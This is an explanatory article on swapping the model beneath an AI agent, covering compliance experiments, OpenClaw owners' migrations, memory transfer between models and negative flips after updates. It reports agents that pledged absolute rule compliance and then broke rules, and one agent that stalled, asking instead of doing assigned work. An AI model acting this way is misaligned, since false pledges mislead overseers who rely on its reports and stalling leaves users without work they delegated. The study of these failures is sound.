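Replacing GLM with Gemma raised compliance by 3.3 points (interval 0.7 to 6.2), and replacing DeepSeek with Gemma raised it by 2.5 (0.1 to 5.3). The difference between GLM and DeepSeek was 0.7 points (−1.8 to 3.5), within the variation between repeated runs. Kang and colleagues conclude that whether an agent behaves the same after a swap depends on which two models are involved.

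These effects are small, and the evidence for the 2.5-point difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is thin. The researchers did not correct for testing several comparisons at once, and with a correction that difference would no longer be statistically significant. Gemma's 5.8-point gain from the persona and memories would easily remain significant.

The number of distinct scenarios also matters, not just the total of 5,760 runs. A gap of 3.3 points is about 16 of the 480 runs that each model had in a condition, and a single scenario accounts for 40 of those runs (eight versions, each repeated five times). One scenario that GLM tended to misjudge could have produced the whole difference. A further 80 runs, 60 of them GLM's, had no clear final answer and weren't counted.

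The result for GLM and DeepSeek doesn't prove that a swap between them is safe either. Its interval includes a drift of 3.5 points, which is more than the difference detected between GLM and Gemma. It also compares overall rates, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out. If GLM's failures (6.2% of runs) and DeepSeek's (5.5%) fell on entirely different items, the swap would change the outcome in nearly 12% of cases.

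### Every model promised to comply

All three models pledged strong or absolute commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the persona. Their pledges averaged between 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5. The say-do gap, the share of runs in which an agent pledged this commitment and then broke a rule, was 6.2% for GLM, 5.5% for DeepSeek and 2.9% for Gemma.

Every agent made the pledge, so the gap is just the failure rate and doesn't show that some models are more hypocritical than others. An operator who asked the agents about their commitments would have learned nothing about which model to choose or whether a swap had changed anything. Kang and colleagues accept that a harder question, such as asking the agent to recall the policy for a specific situation, might have distinguished the models, but they didn't try one.

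This is a problem for measures of identity that depend on what agents say about themselves. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines a persistence score by asking an agent in successive sessions for something like a summary of who it is and what it plans to do, then averaging how similar the answers are. The score can detect an agent that has lost its persona altogether, as Paul had. But it would probably have stayed high after a swap between any two of Kang and colleagues' models, because the persona file supplies most of the answer.

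The company can learn more about the expenses assistant's new model by giving it a €620 claim from an impatient sales director and seeing whether it sends the claim to a manager. The equivalent mistake here would be to ask the model whether it will send claims above €500 to a manager and switch it on after a firm yes.

### How much the persona contributed

The same persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points, from 91.2% of runs without them, and had no detectable effect on the other two models. This moved Gemma from the worst of the three to the best. An operator choosing the most compliant model would therefore have picked Gemma only after testing with the agent's files loaded.

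The effect on Gemma was largest, at 10 points, when somebody argued that the rule wasn't legitimate. Kang and colleagues suggest that the memories, which describe the agent resisting pressure in the past, may have helped against this kind of argument. One memory fits that explanation, because it describes a colleague claiming that everyone skips a review. But another describes refusing a manager, and Gemma's gain under pressure from a manager was only 2.5 points and not statistically significant. Each of these figures comes from 120 runs, so the pattern may not mean much.

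The researchers used what they call a substrate dominance test to judge whether the files or the model had more influence. They compared the new model's compliance with the files to both the old model's compliance with the same files and the new model's compliance without them. If the old model's figure is closer, the files have more influence; otherwise, the model does.

When GLM replaces Gemma, GLM's result with the files is 93.8%. This is 0.2 points from its own result without them and 3.3 points from Gemma's result with them, so the model dominates. When Gemma replaces GLM, Gemma's result with the files is 97.1%. This is 5.8 points from its own result without them and 3.3 points from GLM's result with them, so the files dominate. The same comparison for all six possible swaps, using the published figures, shows the model dominating in three and the files in three.

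The label "files dominate" can be misleading, though. The persona pushed Gemma from below GLM's level of compliance to above it. Without the persona and memories, the most and least compliant models were about 2.8 points apart, and with them they were 3.3 points apart. The files changed how one model behaved, but they didn't make the three behave more alike, which the operator's argument requires them to do.

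The note in the anchored condition didn't help either. It told the agent that its infrastructure had changed, that its "identity, values, and accumulated experience remain unchanged", and that it should return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift. None of the three models complied significantly more or less as a result. This isn't very surprising, because the note doesn't say how the previous model made decisions, so the new model has nothing to compare its own decisions with.

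The experiment tested only part of an agent's external state. The naked condition removed the persona and memories but kept the rules for each domain, so it doesn't show what would happen to an agent that lost its instructions. The persona was generic, and the results can't show how a model handles notes its predecessor wrote. The questions were also multiple-choice, which hides differences in how agents work, and the judging model may read some models' answers more accurately than others'.

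### OpenClaw owners change models

Owners of OpenClaw agents faced an unplanned test of the same question in April 2026. On 3 April, Anthropic told subscribers that from noon Pacific time the next day, their Claude subscriptions would no longer cover third-party harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as writing that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

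OpenClaw users could still use Claude if they bought extra usage or paid through the API. Anthropic also offered refunds and a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). But Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* notes that $20-a-month subscriptions had been supporting agents that sometimes ran all day and night. One owner spent over $400 on Claude through the API in a single week, according to *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, and for many hobbyists a price like that has the same effect as withdrawing the model.

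Vladimir Orany, a software engineer, had already moved his agent, Jean, from Claude to OpenAI's Codex model in mid-March, because Anthropic's terms ruled out using a subscription with OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw vs Claude Code* (2026) he wrote, "The shell stayed the same, the personality did not." Jean had previously taken tasks and pushed them forward, but after the move it often summarised the problem and asked whether it should do anything. Orany compared the change to swapping a senior developer for an intern.

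Orany is more careful about causes in his later post, *How to Survive OpenClaw on Codex* (2026). Jean often didn't answer during the first two weeks, and Orany blamed the model before he traced the silence to OpenClaw. Recent releases had tightened security so that the agent couldn't run tools, and he had not set up a channel for approving them. A very large stored session was also using up the computer's memory and restarting the harness, sometimes two or three times an hour.

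With those faults fixed, Jean still explained what it was going to do instead of doing it. This part of the change is the most likely to have come from the model, though Orany couldn't rule out the harness's own prompt text as the cause. He could have learned more by running Jean on Claude through the API for a day, with the same OpenClaw release and tasks.

The owner with the $400 bill similarly wrote that Claude took ownership of problems, while Codex failed to work and was "ghosting me". Orany had traced unanswered messages to OpenClaw, so that complaint is weak evidence about Codex.

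In *Anthropic Broke My OpenClaw Stack. GPT 5.4 Put It Back Together*, an account of rebuilding his system around GPT-5.4, Solomon Neas also lists the billing change, Anthropic's unclear technical limits and OpenClaw's own bugs as separate sources of trouble. One of his worst failures, a crash on every message, came from a wrongly formatted file object in code he had written. He also had to rewrite his agent's rules because the agent ignored general guidance such as preferring local tools. The version that worked listed forbidden commands by name and quoted the excuses he wanted the agent to stop making. Neas fixed the crash before April and rewrote the rules after that, but he doesn't say which model was running at the time, so the model swap may not have been the reason.

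These anecdotes come from a few people who chose to write about their agents, and none of them ran the old and new models side by side, so we can't tell from them how often a swap changes an agent's personality. But the anecdotes do show that an owner can easily mistake a billing problem or a software fault for a change in the model.

Orany's remedy also bears on the argument from the files, because he had to change them to get back something like the old conduct. He asked Jean to audit AGENTS.md, SOUL.md and TOOLS.md and suggest how they could turn it "from philosopher to a doer". He then revised the files over several sessions, collecting replies he disliked and asking what should change. Kang and colleagues' results make it plausible that the files needed changing, since text that works on one model may do little on another.

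Anthropic partly reversed its policy within weeks. In May it announced a monthly credit that subscribers could spend on agents such as OpenClaw, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reported. The code-editor company Zed gave the planned amounts as $20 to $200 a month, depending on the subscription. Anthropic paused the credit on 15 June, the day it was due to start. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, use through third-party apps still counted against ordinary subscription limits. Owners who had left Claude because of the price could then have gone back, though some had already rewritten their files for another model.

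### The same decisions in a different manner

Suppose the expenses company tests a new model thoroughly and finds that it approves, refers and returns exactly the same claims as the old one. But the new model is chattier, and instead of sending the report on Fridays, it asks whether anyone wants it. Is the agent still the same?

Some of the difficulty comes from how the company scored its test. If it had recorded "asks before acting" as an outcome, along with approving and returning, the two models' decisions would not have matched. Initiative is part of an agent's conduct, and a test can measure it this way. Tone is harder to measure, and it can come from the model's training even when no file mentions it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces GPT-5.5's habit of using goblin metaphors to training for a "Nerdy" personality, during which OpenAI unintentionally gave high rewards to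 metaphors about creatures. A sober persona file may suppress such a habit, but its author would first have to know about it.

An auditor could reasonably call this the same agent, because the same rules led to the same decisions and there is a continuous record of who authorised the assistant to make them. The auditor would also want evidence that the rules were in the model's context when it decided. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) propose a way to measure this.

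They divide an agent's identity into ingredients, such as its name, role and constraints, and check which are active at each step, meaning present in a form that can affect the model's next output. Weak persistence is the share of windows of several steps in which every ingredient is active at some point. Strong persistence is the share in which all are active at the same step, so it can never be higher than weak persistence.

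Suppose the assistant's harness trims the receipt rule from a long session just before it retrieves the note about Lisbon taxis. Each is in the context at some point within a few minutes, so the assistant could have answered a question about either one at the right moment. But the model never had both at the same step, so it could not have applied them together to a Lisbon claim. That window satisfies weak persistence but not strong persistence. An auditor should also check the step at which the assistant decided, because a window can satisfy strong persistence even if the rule and the note were in the context together only after the decision.

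Kang and colleagues describe this as a distinction between behavioural and structural persistence. Their results show that structural persistence doesn't guarantee the same conduct. In the baseline runs, all three models received the same persona and memories, so all three would have had the same strong persistence score for those ingredients, but Gemma still complied more often than the others. Perrier and Bennett offer a theory and a method of measurement but don't apply either to a working agent. Their method could at least have caught the fault that affected Paul.

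A colleague in the finance department might answer differently from the auditor. She used to leave on Friday knowing that the report would go out, and now she has to stay until the assistant asks. The jokes may not bother her. For her, the assistant is the same if she can hand over the same work with the same supervision, and it now needs more.

The owner of a personal agent may care about things the auditor ignores. Orany concluded that without Claude his OpenClaw agent was "no longer quite the same creature", even though it kept its name and accumulated memory. He was describing what the agent was like to work with, so a perfect match on 500 test decisions would not show that he was wrong.

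*Position* (2025), an earlier paper by Perrier and Bennett, holds that context determines which of an agent's properties should be continuous, and to what degree. It adds that an agent must also be able to change. This allows for all three answers, if each person says which properties they mean. An expenses department can probably accept the auditor's answer once it has fixed the Friday report, since nobody there chose the assistant for companionship. Someone who has talked to the same agent every day for a year may have chosen it for companionship, so the auditor's answer may not be enough for them.

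## Whether a new model can use the old model's memories

Kang and colleagues used three invented memories, so their work doesn't show how well a new model can use notes that its predecessors wrote over two years. The expenses assistant has such notes, including the one about the exception for Lisbon taxi receipts. After a swap, the new model can apply that exception only if the old model wrote it down clearly and the harness retrieves it at the right moment.

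### Who writes a memory and who reads it

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) divides the work of remembering into four roles. The actor has the experience, for example by deciding a claim. The writer turns that experience into stored memory, and the reader uses the memory later. The embedder, a separate model, helps the software search the stored memories. In many agents, one language model is the actor, writer and reader. When the operator replaces that model, the new one has to read the memories the old one wrote.

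How much this matters depends on the format of the memory. Goyal and Ray compared four.

| Format | What the system keeps | What the reader receives | How a fact gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message | The whole history, every time | The history outgrows the model's context window |
| Retrieved passages | The transcript, cut into chunks | The few chunks that best match the question | The search picks the wrong chunks |
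| Model-written notes | A summary in the writer's words | The summary, or most of it | The writer leaves the fact out or garbles it |
| Fixed-schema records | Entries in fields that a designer chose | The entries that bear on the question | The designer made no field for it |

The transcript would contain the finance department's original message about the Lisbon exception, with its reasons. The notes have one line about it. A fixed-schema record might have the supplier's name, the missing item (a tax number) and the decision (accept).

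OpenClaw's memory combines model-written notes with search, so a fact can disappear at either stage.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, that an embedder computes from a piece of text. The embedder is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so "cab fare" is near "taxi receipt" even though they share no words. To search a memory, the software embeds the question, compares the result with the stored vector of each chunk, and gives the reader the text of the best matches but none of the vectors.

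The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real vectors contain many numbers, and both embedders in Google's *Embeddings* produce 3,072 by default.

Two embedders can produce vectors that have the same length but aren't comparable. Training rewards an embedder for placing texts correctly relative to one another, but it doesn't fix which direction represents which meaning. Suppose an old embedder represents taxi receipts as (1, 0) and hotel bills as (0, 1), while a new one does the reverse. Each works by itself, but if the software embeds a question about taxis with the new embedder and searches the old vectors, the best match is a hotel bill. The database raises no error, because every vector has the expected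 length.

According to *Migrate to a new embedding model*, a guide from the database company Neo4j, changing the embedder requires new vectors for the whole store, even when the old and new vectors have the same length. OpenClaw rebuilds its entire index automatically if the owner switches between Google's embedders or changes the vector length.

An operator who replaces only the language model can keep the embedder and the index, but one who leaves a provider altogether may lose the language model and the embedder at once. If an OpenClaw owner has chosen a specific remote embedder and it stops responding, OpenClaw reports that memory is unavailable instead of silently switching to keyword matching.

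### Two models and 48 histories

Goyal and Ray tested the formats on 48 scripted histories with 160 questions each. Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote notes and fixed-schema records for every history. Each model then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other's. The questions covered direct facts, changes over time, contradictions, aliases and combinations of facts. Names and answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training or guessed them. Software marked an answer correct only if the code matched exactly.

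| Format | Reader | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's memory | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.1 |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0 |

With the full transcript, which needs no writer, Llama scored 71.2% and Qwen 91.1%. With retrieved passages they scored 53.5% and 56.5%.

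To compare swaps, Goyal and Ray define retained performance as

(accuracy with the old model's memory − chance) / (accuracy with the new model's own memory − chance)

Chance performance is effectively zero here, so retained performance is a model's score with the other model's notes divided by its score with its own. When Qwen replaces Llama and reads Llama's notes, it scores 0.3391, compared with 0.4719 with its own notes, so it retains about 72% of its performance. When Llama replaces Qwen, it retains about 126%, because it does better with Qwen's notes than with its own.

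Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions before collecting these results, each with a threshold of 5 points, and two failed. They wrongly predicted that notes would lose more than 5 points of retained performance after a swap, and that notes would lose at least 5 points more than fixed-schema records. Both estimates were about −1.5 points, a small effect opposite to the one predicted. Each estimate averaged swaps in both directions, so a 28% loss in one nearly cancelled a 26% gain in the other. An operator swaps in only one direction, so the average is of little use for deciding whether to swap.

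The scores in the table depended much more on which model wrote the notes than on which model read them. Llama's notes scored 37.6% when Llama read them and 33.9% when Qwen did, while Qwen's notes scored about 47% with either reader. This suggests that most of the apparent incompatibility came from Llama taking worse notes. In a calibration test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space.

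A company that replaced Llama with Qwen and kept Llama's notes would see accuracy fall from 37.6% to 33.9%, even though Qwen is much better at reading a transcript. Accuracy would be 13.3 points higher if Qwen had notes it wrote itself.

To trace the losses, Goyal and Ray gave the reader model the right stored item, then the original event, and measured how much accuracy rose each time. For notes, missing or damaged content accounted for 80% of the loss and search for only 6%. For retrieved passages, search accounted for 81%. When Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, so unfamiliar phrasing probably wasn't the problem.

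The fixed-schema records barely changed with the writer, but they had a large advantage because Goyal and Ray built the schema from the same event fields that made up the histories. The schema therefore had a place for nearly everything a question could cover, whereas a real finance department makes exceptions that nobody planned a field for. The reader also searched these records by a different method and had a larger store, so the format alone doesn't explain the high scores.

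### A half-finished index

Goyal and Ray confirmed their prediction about embedders when they upgraded one, bge-large-en, from version 1.0 to 1.5. Both versions produce vectors of 1,024 numbers, so old and new vectors fit in the same index. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old index and 54.5% after they re-embedded everything, a gain of 11.9 points. With half of the vectors old and half new, the gain was only 5.0 points. An operator could easily miss the smaller gain, because the agent still works slightly better and nothing crashes.

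It may also be a mild case, because the two versions of bge-large-en are closely related and their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.904. Vectors from two unrelated embedders would probably match far less well, and an index that mixed them might do worse than the old one.

Even the fully upgraded search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. It used only embeddings, whereas OpenClaw combines them with a keyword search that matches exact strings such as identifiers. Keyword search might have helped with Goyal and Ray's random codes, and it should help an expenses assistant find an invoice number.

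Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, postpones re-embedding by keeping the old vectors and using a small adapter to convert each new query into the old embedder's space. The adapter is trained on a sample of texts that both embedders have processed. One version only rotates or flips the whole space, which would be enough to fix the taxi and hotel example. In Vejendla's tests, the adapters recovered 95–99% of the retrieval performance of full re-embedding and added less than 10 microseconds per query. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing an old index this way only defers the cost of re-embedding. That trade-off matters for a company with a billion documents. Re-embedding one of Goyal and Ray's histories cost about 1.3 cents, so the owner of a single agent has little reason to postpone it.

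### Repairing inherited notes

Notes are harder to repair than an index. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it had with memory built for it. They tried rewriting the existing notes without other sources, and rebuilding the notes from the raw history.

Rewriting from the notes alone failed for all 48 histories in both directions. With the raw history, Qwen repaired 34 of the 48, at a median cost of $0.76 per success. Llama repaired none because every attempt hit the output limit before it finished. A higher limit might have changed that. On average, repair from the raw history scored 8.9 points higher than repair from the notes. This confirmed the last of the four predictions, but the average again combines two very different directions.

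Qwen's notes didn't need the repair that Llama failed to make, since in the main test Llama answered better from them than from its own. Rewriting them probably did damage, and in a related test Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. This is a reason for operators to try the old notes unchanged before letting a new model rewrite them. In an agent like OpenClaw, where the model maintains its own long-term memory file, the new model can start rewriting the notes without being asked.

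These results all come from one pair of small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The histories were scripted and fit within both models' context windows, and each question about them had one right answer. They did not include the preferences and partly settled arguments that fill a real agent's notes.

### Larger models pick up habits as well as facts

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, tested larger open models on series of shopping, travel planning and web search tasks in which later tasks depended on earlier ones. They replaced the model partway through a series and gave the new model the old model's full history, including its reasoning.

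The new model tended to adopt the old one's habits. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the small model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model. Choi and colleagues measure this as

shift = (new model with old history − new model alone) / (old model alone − new model alone)

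A shift of 0 means the habit didn't transfer, and 1 means the new model fully adopted it. If the expenses assistant's old model asked for confirmation on 40% of claims, and its replacement would normally ask on 10% but asks on 31% after reading the old logs, the shift is 21/30, or 0.7.

Inheriting memories from a stronger model generally raised the new model's success rate, and inheriting them from a weaker one lowered it. The pattern persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with identical successes and failures before the swap, so inherited mistakes can't be the whole explanation. They caution that the change in the new model's habits may not have caused the change in its success rate.

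Summaries reduced the transfer of habits, which helped when the larger model took over but hurt when the smaller one did. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from Qwen3.5-4B, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the raw history and 29.9% with a summary, though it would have done even better with its own history. When Qwen3.5-4B took over from Qwen3.5-27B, its success rate was 28.6% with the raw history and 14.7% with a summary.

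Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found a similar pattern in commercial models that took over coding tasks halfway through. They measured how much of the quality gap between a cheap model and an expensive one each handover recovered. Every handover kept the edited files, but some removed the log of the first model's work.

| Handover | Gap recovered with the full log | Gap recovered without the log |
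|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 36% | 84% |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 79% | 53% |

For the Claude pair, having Opus continue from Haiku's full log cost an average of $1.61 per task. Restarting with Opus cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's discarded work, and solved more tasks. These handovers took place within one job, so they are weaker evidence of how well a new model can use a note from last year.

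Goyal and Ray's advice to keep the raw history is compatible with these results, because a company can store old transcripts without loading them into every session. A new model can then rebuild its notes from them. If the new model is stronger than the old one, this is probably the better arrangement.

For agents that switch back and forth between a weaker and a stronger model, Choi and colleagues propose summarising the weaker model's history when the stronger one takes over and leaving the stronger model's history intact. This method beat passing on the raw history in all 16 comparisons, once by only 0.6 points. The histories included the models' raw reasoning, which the standard APIs for Claude, GPT and Gemini don't expose, so operators of those models can't fully copy the method.

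### Translating memories with Rosetta Memory

Other studies disagree about how well memories transfer between models. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) moved coding memories between GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that models performed better with another model's memories than with none, but worse than with their own. *MemCollab* (2026) reports that direct transfer can lower performance, and suggests that memories mix useful knowledge with the quirks of the model that produced them.

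In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to remove those quirks by placing two small language models between the agent and its memory. One rewrites each new memory, using a profile of the model that produced it. The other rewrites stored memories for the model about to read them, using that model's profile. A profile contains the model's name, a short description and details such as its size and preferred reading style.

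In one example, the question was which of two films had the younger director. GPT-5.4 mini had written down one director's birth year and a reminder to look up the other's. The writing model combined these notes with the retrieved evidence, kept both names and both birth years, and dropped the reminder. The reading model then presented the facts as a table for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and as a chain of evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

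Yang and colleagues ran many mixed sequences of commercial models, kept the 30% with the best results, and trained the two small models on the rewrites in those sequences. They more often sampled the models that had gained least so far.

Yang and colleagues also had seven commercial models write memories for 34 questions from each of two question sets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and had every model answer from its own memories and from every other model's. The score, F1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with the correct answer's, with 100 as a perfect match. With unmodified memories, models scored 13.7 points higher on HotpotQA and 25.9 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA when they read their own. Every model appears equally often as writer and as reader on both sides of this comparison, so differences in skill cancel out and the advantage reflects how well writer and reader match.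 The same calculation on Goyal and Ray's notes gives an advantage of only 1.7 points. The results may differ because of the kind of memory, since the models in Yang and colleagues' study wrote brief working notes on a single question.

Rosetta Memory reduced the same-model advantage to about zero. Average scores also nearly doubled. On HotpotQA the average was 29.7 with unmodified memories and 57.3 with rewritten ones, and on 2WikiMultihopQA it rose from 38.8 to 75.1. These averages imply that models reading their own memories also gained around 15 points, so part of the benefit comes from tidier memories rather than translation.

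Rosetta Memory scored 65.8 on HotpotQA in the main test, compared with 55.2 for the best of ten other methods. It mostly kept its lead when Yang and colleagues tested it with models that were not used in its training. It was less dependable in the worst cases, improving the lowest score for four of six reading models on HotpotQA and three of six on 2WikiMultihopQA.

These memories lasted for two to four steps of one question, and the test sets had between 62 and 159 questions. Nobody has shown that the method works on notes that are two years old. It also cannot restore a fact that the original writer left out, which was the main problem with Llama's notes.

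### The expenses assistant's notes

The company should first check which exceptions its notes contain, while finance staff still remember the ones that are missing. It can move recurring exceptions into records with fixed fields for the supplier, missing item, decision, approver and date. The exception for the Lisbon taxi firm fits this format easily. A note that one manager wants to see all conference claims together may not fit, and can stay in ordinary prose.

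If the company has kept the original chat, it can have the new model write new notes from it and ask someone in finance to review the differences. It should keep the old notes unchanged until the review is done, with a record of which model wrote them. Goyal and Ray found that they could use 20 test questions to predict a memory's score on the full test, with an average error of about 10 points. A short check could reveal that the assistant has lost most of its exceptions, but it could easily miss the loss of one.

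Keeping the chat puts employees' privacy at risk. Two years of expense claims include hotel addresses, dinner companions, pharmacy receipts and explanations about a sick child. The notes leave out most of this, which makes them less useful for repairs but less harmful if they leak. Rebuilding the notes also means sending the whole history to the new model's provider, which may be a company the employees never expected to receive it.

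Where the organisation's policy allows it, Goyal and Ray recommend keeping an encrypted copy with limited access and a clear deletion schedule. Deleting messages must also cover the notes, records and search index the system made from them, or the information will survive in another form. The company could instead keep only the messages in which finance staff approved an exception, and delete the rest once it has settled the accounts. This would protect employees better, but a later model could not recover an exception that nobody recognised at the time.

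## Why a better model can break a working process

An expenses assistant that keeps all its notes and moves to a model with higher test scores can still get some claims wrong that it used to handle correctly. Its overall accuracy can rise despite these new errors, because the new model may correct a larger number of old ones.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the company tests both models on 1,000 old claims. The old model decides 850 correctly and the new model decides 900 correctly, but the new model gets 40 of the old model's 850 wrong.

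| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The improvement of 50 claims is 90 positive flips minus 40 negative ones. Someone who compares only the totals will miss the 40 negative flips.

The negative flip rate is the probability that the new model fails on a case, given that the old model succeeded:

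NFR = Pr[new wrong | old right] = 40/850 ≈ 4.7%

Some researchers divide by all the cases instead, which gives 4.0% here. The two rates differ more when the old model was weak. If it got 30 cases out of 100 right and the new model gets 6 of those wrong, the rate is 20% by the first definition and 6% by the second. The first is more useful to an operator who wants to know how much of a working process will stop working.

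As with drift, some of the flips may be replication variance. If the company reran the old model and it failed on 15 of the 850 claims it got right the first time, only about 25 of the 40 negative flips would be due to the new model.

Low rates matter more in long processes. Suppose a process has 20 steps, and each step that used to work now has a 0.5% chance of failing. If the steps fail independently, the share of previously successful runs that now fail is

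1 − (1 − 0.005)^20 ≈ 9.5%

At 4.7% per step, about 62% of runs would fail. That assumes failures are independent, which is close to the worst case. Failures at 0.5% per step can spoil at most 10% of runs, and if they all occur in the same runs (say, those with receipts from one supplier), only 0.5% of runs fail. Checks that catch an error before the next step also reduce the damage.

### How many successes an update loses

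*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured negative flips in four updates to small open-weight models, including the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The researchers trained an adapter (a small set of extra parameters) for each task on both the old and the new model, as companies often do. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.7% with Llama 1 to 72.9% with Llama 2. Yet 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong, and slightly more went from wrong to right. Llama 2 therefore gave wrong answers to about 14% of the questions that Llama 1 had answered correctly.

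In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also compared Llama 2 with Llama 3, a much larger jump in ability. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved maths problems and wrote short programs. Each model attempted each task once at temperature 0, which makes the results repeatable.

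In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied a task closer to office work. They had models grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, then compared those grades with ones from human assessors. They kept two sets of instructions fixed while testing successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Under UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. Under EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a list of questions, and those ratings are converted into a grade.

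The table converts selected results to the same measure, the share of the old model's successes that became failures with the new model. Yu and colleagues used two collections of queries and reported combined flips, so their results appear as ranges.

| Update | Task | Change in accuracy, points | Successes lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Language understanding (HellaSwag) | +8.3 | 4.4% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
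| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | School maths (GSM8K) | +8.6 | 35% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 2.6% | Sheng and Lu |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Short programs (MBPP) | +2.2 | 10.1% | Sheng and Lu |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Hard multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | +8.2 | 27.4% | Sheng and Lu |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Competition maths (MATH) | +1.8 | 55.2% | Sheng and Lu |
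| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Relevance grades (UMBRELA) | −0.4 to +1.6 | 4–5% | Yu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Relevance grades (UMBRELA) | −20 to −22 | 46–50% | Yu and colleagues |

Much of the spread probably comes from how reliable the old model was. A model that guesses gets some answers right by luck, and its successor won't necessarily guess the same way. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the new versions failed 29% to 47% of the questions that the old ones had answered correctly. Mistral v0.2 solved only 449 of the 5,000 MATH problems, so the loss of 248 of them is weak evidence about work it could do reliably. Qwen2.5 answered 1,196 of the school maths problems correctly, and Qwen3 got 31 of those wrong. Companies mostly give agents work that they already do well, so the lower loss rates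 are probably the better guide to what companies will see.

The GPT-5 Mini result is harder to dismiss. Yu and colleagues describe its 28.0% regression rate as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all judgments. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the human assessors on 56–60% of passages, so losing 28% of those agreements would lower the agreement rate by at most 17 points. It actually fell by 20 to 22 points. GPT-5 Mini must therefore have got wrong nearly half of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini got right.

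The same update raised agreement under the EXAM instructions, by 6.1 points on one collection and 1.0 on the other. A company that had tested GPT-5 Mini with one set of instructions could not have predicted how it would do with the other set. Agreement varied even more across the Qwen family. Under EXAM, agreement on the 2019 collection fell from 47.9% with Qwen2.5 to 15.2% with Qwen3, then rose to 56.4% with Qwen3.5. An operator who moved directly from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.5 would have avoided the drop.

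Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 points, so random variation can't explain large changes in the average. But they don't report how often individual judgments changed between those runs, so some of the 4–5% that Gemini 3.8 Flash lost may be due to random variation.

### Training for compatibility and predicting failures

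Echterhoff and colleagues tried to prevent negative flips by training the new model to stay closer to the old one. They took the new model's adapter for a task and trained it further on the same examples to produce what they call a compatibility adapter. During this training, they pulled the adapter's probabilities towards the new model's where it predicted the next token correctly, and towards the old model's where it didn't.

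For the Llama 1 to Llama 2 update on HellaSwag, this method cut negative flips by about 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10% of all answers. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, which explains part of the reduction because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to produce negative flips. But total errors fell by only about 24%, so the method did more than raise accuracy.

Training the new model to resemble its predecessor helped much less when the new model was already far ahead. In the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, negative flips on HellaSwag rose slightly, from 3.09% to 3.33%. Phi 1 could solve only 3.4% of the school maths problems, and training Phi 1.5 to resemble it lowered the newer model's score by 3 points. Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility may not be worth pursuing with such a weak predecessor.

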